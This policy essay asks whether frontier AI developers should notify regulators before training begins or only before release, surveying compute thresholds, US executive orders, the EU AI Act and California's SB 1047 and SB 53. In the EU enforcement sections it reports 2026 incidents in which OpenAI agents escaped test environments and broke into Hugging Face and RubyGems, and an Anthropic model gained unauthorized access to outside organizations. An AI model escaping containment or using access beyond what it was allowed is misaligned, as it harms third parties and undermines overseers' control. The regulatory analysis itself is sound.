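# Should Regulators Be Notified Before Frontier AI Training Begins, or Only Before Release?

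## What a regulator can know at each stage of a model's development

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that ranks among the most capable of its time. Developers produce each one in a training run, which often takes weeks or months. During the run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts its data well. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have asked developers to report such models to a public authority, but they have disagreed about when. A developer can notify the authority when it plans the run, during the run, when its own staff begin to use the model, or shortly before releasing it to customers.

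Before training, a developer can give a regulator its plans, budgets and forecasts, but there is no model to test. By the time of release, it can also provide test results, but the weights already exist and its staff may have worked with them for months.

### From plan to release

Before a training run starts, the developer has to reserve chips, collect data and fix a budget, so it knows roughly how large the computation will be, what it will cost, where it will take place and when it should end. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what companies could disclose at this point, including start and end dates, the expected amount of computation, a description of the data (such as whether it contains biological sequences), the location, ownership and security of the computing cluster, and the teams that will test the finished model,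 with the time they will have. Belfield argues that this would add little work, which seems right because the company already holds the information. Confidentiality is a harder problem because competitors could work out release dates and cost structures from the same facts, so Belfield would share some of them only with trusted recipients such as the developer's home government.

The list also includes the model's expected capability, which the developer can only forecast. Developers forecast from scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking the amount of data and computation to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly enough to forecast, but particular skills do not always follow it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed to abilities that seem to jump while loss improves gradually, and to tasks on which larger models did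 worse for a time. Belfield suggests cross-checking duration, computation, dataset size and expected capability, which ought to fit together. If they do not, an official can question the developer. That might expose a careless or dishonest notice, but the official still would not know whether the model will be able to help someone make a pathogen.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of word fragments, called tokens, and learns to predict the next one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the start of this large run as the beginning of the model's lifecycle. As the run proceeds, developers can gradually replace forecasts with measurements. They track the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, and can test saved copies of the partly trained model, although a weak result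 halfway through is poor evidence about the finished model.

In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent by fine-tuning it on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Testing only the pretrained model can therefore badly understate the capabilities of the released version. An evaluator can examine something close to that version only towards the end of post-training.

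Staff can use the model for coding, research or work on its successor before any customer does. The developer then sees how the model behaves, and what goes wrong, over weeks of real work with real permissions. A short laboratory test rarely produces this evidence, and a regulator sees it only if the company shares it. Internal use can be large. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the industry, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in October 2026.

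No one knows until a model is released how many people will rely on it, what they will attempt with it and which safeguards they will break. Outside developers also connect it to tools and memory, or let it attempt a problem many times, and Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a growing share of capability arises this way. A regulator can know more at release than at any earlier stage, but that knowledge is still incomplete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but that people often discover capabilities only after training, or even after deployment.

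### Notification, safety duties and licensing

A notification duty requires the developer to inform an authority but gives the authority no power to refuse permission. A safety duty requires the developer to take precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft or testing for dangerous abilities, whether or not it must also report. Under licensing, the developer must wait for permission.

Public debate often confuses these kinds of rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a licence to train, under which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mandatory testing on its own is a safety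 duty, but it becomes a form of permission if the government can also block a model that fails. A bare notice that a run will begin in March is much weaker than either, but it starts to work like a licence if the law makes the developer wait a month after filing or lets the authority halt the run.

An authority's powers should depend on how much it can prove from the information it has. Heim and Koessler's rule is that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. By that rule, the expected size of a training run can justify requiring a notice, an evaluation and a few early precautions that the developer may drop if later tests show they were unnecessary, but it cannot justify refusing permission to train. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly accepts the size of a run as a first filter but rejects it as a direct basis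 for high-stakes decisions. A requirement to obtain a licence before training is therefore hard to defend on the size of the run alone, while a duty to notify needs much less justification.

### Counting operations

A duty that applies before training needs a trigger that can be determined in advance. Lawmakers usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or multiplication. Lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States.

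A standard estimate needs only two facts about the plan:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the way training works. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four operations more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts the active part.)

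Take a model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the developer has 50,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes six million seconds, or about 69 days. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 6 and 10²⁶ on about day 58.

Given these dates, the wording of a trigger matters as much as the number in it. If a developer must notify the authority when the running total crosses 10²⁶, the authority learns of the run about eleven days before it ends. If the developer must give notice when it expects to cross 10²⁶, the authority can learn of the run before it starts, because the developer already calculated the total when it booked the chips. The European Commission uses the developer's expectation. Its guidelines tell developers to estimate their compute before the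 large run starts, and to keep monitoring the total if the estimate is below the threshold.

In the same example, a developer that dropped a little over a sixth of the data would finish just under the 10²⁶ threshold. Its model would be slightly weaker, and the duty would not apply. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability. That holds for large cuts, but a small cut reduces capability too little to deter much evasion.

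Outsiders can check a model's training compute when its developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, that total implies about 15.6 trillion tokens under the formula. A regulator can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm that figure without seeing the model's design or data.

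There is less agreement on what to include in the compute total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that other models write). The Act's approach looks better now that developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, although it makes the total harder to forecast.

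### How well compute tracks danger

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds because developers can calculate compute before training, it correlates with capability, and it costs enough that a threshold spares universities and small companies. They estimated that the computation for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. However, a fixed threshold protects smaller organizations less as computation gets cheaper. They also cited a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $3 million by the end of 2026.

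The number of models above each threshold has grown accordingly. Epoch AI's count, in which the newest models date from mid-2025, includes 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Very few had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then: xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

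A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover the wider industry as well as the frontier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection on November 30, 2026 against a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that he expected the costs to burden smaller developers most. His objection is strong against costly safety duties but weaker against a notice of a page or two, and a legislature can address it by raising the threshold.

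Other critics doubt the link between the number of operations used to train a model and the danger it poses. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that this relationship was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling hard-coded thresholds “shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk”. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold, which as a first filter only has to pick out models for a closer look. Much of what has happened since has supported Hooker's doubts about the link, though not her view of what a threshold is for.

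Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Distillation speeds this up. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model keeps much of the performance for a fraction of the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as separating capability from the original training run. This only partly undermines early notice, because someone had to train the large model first. If that developer came under the same law, the regulator would have learned of the original run while the capability was still new, though it would not learn of the distilled models.

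Reinforcement learning and reasoning are a more serious problem for the case for early notice. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could follow chips and energy to see who was about to advance, and use scaling laws to judge roughly how far. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make that forecast less reliable, because their gains come from training after the large run and from compute that the developer or customer uses each time the model runs. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and a heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived. Ansari suggests, as a possibility and not a measurement, that a capability which takes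 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Such a model would fall below both of the usual compute thresholds.

Caputo also raised the prospect that pretraining would stall and that many smaller companies would catch up with the leaders. Rising spending has instead made it harder to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of serving customers, but few companies could match it. Compute therefore still identifies the developers at the frontier, even as it becomes a poorer guide to what their next model will do. Ansari criticizes compute thresholds but keeps them as a pre-screen, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the legal research institute LawAI, calls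 them one of the best options currently available.

### Revenue, spending and measured capability

Lawmakers could attach the trigger to the company instead of the model. Accountants already track a company's revenue and its spending on computing. These figures exist before any particular run, and they do not depend on whether capability comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, and it catches a large firm that trains only modest models. Spending is the better measure, but a fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed it then, a few months before it released Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI places above 10²⁵ FLOP. At its 2026 rate, the company spends $1 billion in about ten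 days. A company-level trigger also does not settle which runs to report, and without some minimum size the authority would receive a notice for every experiment.

Caputo discusses a trigger based on data, under which developers would report plans to train on particularly sensitive material. Developers know this in advance too, and the trigger could cover a small biological model that would not meet any compute threshold.

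Measured capability comes closest to what regulators care about, but it is available only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore excluded it as a first filter. They also excluded the number of users, which the European Union applies to online platforms at 45 million a month, because no developer has that number before launch. Capability tests are expensive too, and a developer can tune a model to a benchmark without changing much else. Forecast scores give regulators some evidence earlier. The European Commission lets a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and accepts predicted benchmark results as part of the evidence, with the burden of proof on the developer. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must come forward while the model is still a plan, and capability tests to decide which precautions it needs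 once it exists.

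## Rules that apply before or during training

From January 2024 to January 2025, the US government used the Defense Production Act to make developers report planned training runs. The European Union has required a similar notice since August 2025. California's legislature went further in 2024 and passed a bill requiring precautions before training, but the governor vetoed it.

### Executive Order 14110

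Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their ongoing and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

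The order also set interim thresholds that a developer could apply to a planned run. Developers had to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Commerce could therefore learn from the cluster reports who was able to train such a model, even if no one had planned a run yet.

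The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand information and reports from companies, including for studies of industrial capacity. The Commerce Department could use this power to question companies, but the order did not let the department refuse or delay a training run.

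### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Any American company, or any person or organization in the United States, would have had to email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The questions would have had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but the bureau could have added others. After its first notice, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters.

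The deadlines were January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. A developer planning to start the 69-day run from the earlier example on March 1 would have had to report it by the previous October 15, four and a half months ahead. But if the developer decided on the run in late January and started on February 1, it would finish on about April 11, four days before its next deadline. Few developers could arrange 50,000 chips that quickly, although one that already owned them might.

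Commerce justified the proposal mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Officials wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, whether military suppliers could rely on them, and whether attackers could steal or disable them. They also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. Although the order's title includes the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy", public safety played a smaller part in the argument, probably because the department had to show a link to national defence to use the Act.

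According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, prominent Republican officials argued that the Act did not authorize the reporting duty. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation made a similar case in its comment on the proposal, calling the Act an emergency statute that the government should not use in normal times for purposes unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had already objected in 1992 to peacetime data collection under section 705 as an intrusion on business, and agencies had mostly used the section for one-off surveys.

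Bullock thought the criticism was a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one, because section 705 is broadly worded and Congress had extended the definition of "national defense" to cover matters such as critical infrastructure and energy. No court settled the question. The companies best placed to sue did not object in principle. Anthropic asked for reports to be due twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

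The objection about burden was weaker. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Open-ended questions could have added hours, but the expense would still have been trivial compared with the cost of a training run above 10²⁶ operations.

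Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House called the requirements unnecessarily burdensome. Commerce had not finalized the rule, so no quarterly reports came due. The government collected information only through a mandatory survey, which the bureau issued on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Federal Register notice confirms that the bureau received information through the survey but doesn't name the respondents or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

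This leaves little evidence about whether early notice helped anyone make a better decision. The threshold helps explain why the order covered plans. Commerce said in September 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below it, so a duty that began at release would have produced almost no reports that year.

### Two frameworks in Congress

Senators had published two outlines for a statute, which would have been harder to undo than an executive order. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent oversight body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The outline included no compute threshold and no rule on whether a company needed a licence before starting a particular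 training run.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that separated the stages more clearly. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to notify a federal body during development and protect the model against theft, but would need a licence only for release. The framework covered only extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It fits Heim and Koessler's rule that duties based on crude measures should be light. Congress enacted neither framework.

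### The European Union's two-week clock

The European Union requires notice by law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

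Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer has two weeks to give notice once its advance estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that finishes such an estimate four weeks before the run must therefore give notice at least two weeks before training begins. If the two weeks started only when the running total passed the threshold, on about day 6 in the earlier example, the notice would be due on about day 20 of the 69-day run.

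A developer that finishes its estimate on the eve of the run could wait until day 13 to give notice, when it would already have used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could answer that a company which reserved 50,000 chips months earlier knew the total then, and the Commission's test of what a developer can "reasonably foresee" supports this. Even so, the European rule does not guarantee notice before training. It limits how long a developer may wait to give notice once it knows the total, but the guidelines set no minimum interval between the notice and the start of training.

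The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. It accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30 per cent. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore finish at 1.17 × 10²⁵, and might not have to give notice until partway through the run. Commerce's proposed questions about security and red-teaming would have produced much more information at this stage.

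When a developer distils a smaller model from a parent model, the guidelines also let it leave out the compute that trained the parent. A company that kept the parent for itself and sold only the smaller model might argue that it never had to report the parent's training run. The Commission's broad idea of what counts as a single model weighs against that argument, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can decide the question.

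Classification also requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that these obligations apply from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired. The developer does not need permission to train and can keep training while the Commission considers an argument that the model poses no systemic risk.

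Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a model is released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, that could exclude every model still in training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that using it against unreleased models raises difficult questions. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs.

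The duty to notify applies before release more clearly than the other powers do. The words "will be met" would have little purpose if no duty could arise before release, and the Act's recitals refer to developers knowing the result before training ends. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that its developer never intends to sell in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notice as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to help design its successor may not qualify.

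### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission expected developers with large training runs already planned or under way to notify it within two weeks of that date. It could not fine anyone for the first year. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers during that year and still presents them as its preferred tool. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

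The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention late or missing notices of training.

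The office turned to models in testing after a series of incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers responded that testing falls outside the Act under its research exemption. The outcome will also affect early notice, because knowing about a training run is less useful to a regulator that cannot act until release.

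The Commission also depends on developers to report their own models and incidents. It has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares, 2026). Article 52 lets the Commission classify a model that a developer failed to report, but it first has to find out that the model exists. In July the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

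The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change this procedure. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and there are none in Article 52.

### What France, Germany and Italy obtained

The AI Act almost included no binding rules for these models. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft that set requirements for every foundation model, then the term for general-purpose models, to meet before it reached the market. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. The French start-up Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha also pressed their governments to oppose it.

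That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper during the final negotiations. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and to leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The governments objected to binding rules on models in general and did not separately object to the timing of a notice.

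Opponents of binding rules for model developers lost on the main point, because the EU AI Act binds those developers and carries fines. But they did obtain a narrower law. Its heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, smaller open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that companies helped to write. The compromise also added the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and the accompanying notification requirement. European regulators therefore supervise fewer models closely than Parliament had wanted, but they have a right to earlier notice of those models.

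### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million. At that price, a run would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million, so the bill would not have covered the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the earlier example. As computing became cheaper, the dollar test would have exempted larger and larger runs.

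The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The enrolled text, which is the version that went to the governor, divided the duties by stage:

| Stage | What the developer had to do | What the Attorney General received |
|---|---|---|
| Before initial training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol | A redacted copy of the protocol, and the full version on request |
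| Before release, or any use beyond training and evaluation | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records and put safeguards in place | Nothing automatically |
| Within 30 days of first making the model available | Have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance | The statement |
| After a safety incident | Report it within 72 hours | The report |

The bill required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General before "beginning to initially train a covered model". But the protocol was a safety document, and the bill did not require developers to give a start date, a location or an exact compute figure. An official could have inferred that a developer was preparing a large model without learning when the run would begin. The Attorney General could sue over violations that caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat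 to public safety, but could not withhold permission to train.

The rule in the second row of the table would also have covered internal use. A company would have had to assess a new model before its own engineers could work with it, even if release to customers was months away. The European rules are much less clear about internal use.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Distillation and reasoning models have since strengthened his point about smaller models, but they do not justify the veto, which left large models unregulated along with small ones. A legislature worried about small biological models could add a separate threshold for them, as Biden's order did at 10²³ operations.

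Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. That is a good argument about hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but a weaker one about theft of the weights, because a thief can put a stolen model to any use. The 2026 incidents also count against it, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, before any customer had chosen a setting for them. The damage fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm, but a law based only on the setting of use would not have covered the incidents.

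Newsom's third concern was that the rules would not adapt to a young technology. The bill partly addressed this by directing a state agency to revise the thresholds by 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, but the duties themselves would have stayed fixed. Newsom did not argue that duties before training came too early. His objection to size thresholds did not last. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations but ties its main disclosures to release.

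## Rules that apply at or near release

California's SB 53 became the template for laws in New York and Illinois. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so the federal government invites developers to share their most capable models before release. In June 2026 it also used export controls to take two models away from the public. Most of these rules matter only once there is a model to test, although California also collects some information about how developers use models internally.

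### How California moved from SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to work out an alternative. Their June 2025 report recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as a response to a shortage of evidence. Rules made too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 aims to produce information that later laws can use.

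Senator Wiener wrote the new bill along those lines. It drops SB 1047's requirement to take precautions before training, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The developer must publish the precautions it chooses, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not follow them.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, but it does not have to tell anyone that the run has begun. The main duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

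| What starts the duty | What a large developer provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Being a large frontier developer | A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | The public |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | A transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| Using its models internally | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
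| A critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case |

SB 53's summaries of internal use come closest to early notice, because California officials can learn from them about a dangerous model before any customer has it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The published framework must also cover the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight during internal use.

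They may not learn quickly, though. Suppose the developer in the earlier example finishes its run on day 69 and gives the model to its engineers on day 100. If it sent its last quarterly summary on day 95, the next is due on about day 186, six months after training began. By then the engineers will have used the model for nearly three months. The summary covers the developer's assessment of risk, so it doesn't have to include facts that a notice of training would contain, such as the size of the run.

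SB 53 is intended to gather evidence, but its incident reporting also has a gap. The law counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model's deception of its own developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in one of the year's most informative failures, but California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

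California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Like Newsom, she rejected a version that would have restricted release and then signed a law that relies on disclosure.

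The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Large developers must also file a statement with the office identifying themselves and their owners. From this statement, the office will learn who is building frontier models, but not when they plan to train one. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

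Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The paper supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's interest in seeing models before release grew out of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic showed a limited group of technology companies and security researchers Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. The White House soon began talks with the industry, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but withdrew it, saying it could hinder American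 competitiveness. That draft reportedly set a 90-day review period.

Less than two weeks later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised order, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). It shortened the review period to a maximum of 30 days. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the delay and softer language as further signs of technology executives' influence over the White House.

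*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) uses measured capability as its trigger. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

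A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although Crowell & Moring describe them as counting back from public release. If partners had the model three weeks before the public did, officials could start testing it 51 days before the public launch.

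Biden's order required reports but did not seek access to the models. Under Trump's order, officials can test a model but have no right to hear about a training run in advance. That is a reasonable trade-off if the purpose is to find and repair weaknesses in government software, which requires a working model. But it gives officials little time to prepare for a model whose risks take months to address.

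The order also leaves most of the technical work to security agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, should lead evaluation because the government's established evaluators already work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

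Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In June, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden therefore called the American approach comparatively light-touch in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They also warned that companies that did not take part might find it harder to win government contracts.

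### The charge that the framework works as a licence

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos and Fable. The department relied on export control law, to which the disclaimer in section 3(c) does not apply. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules for using it.

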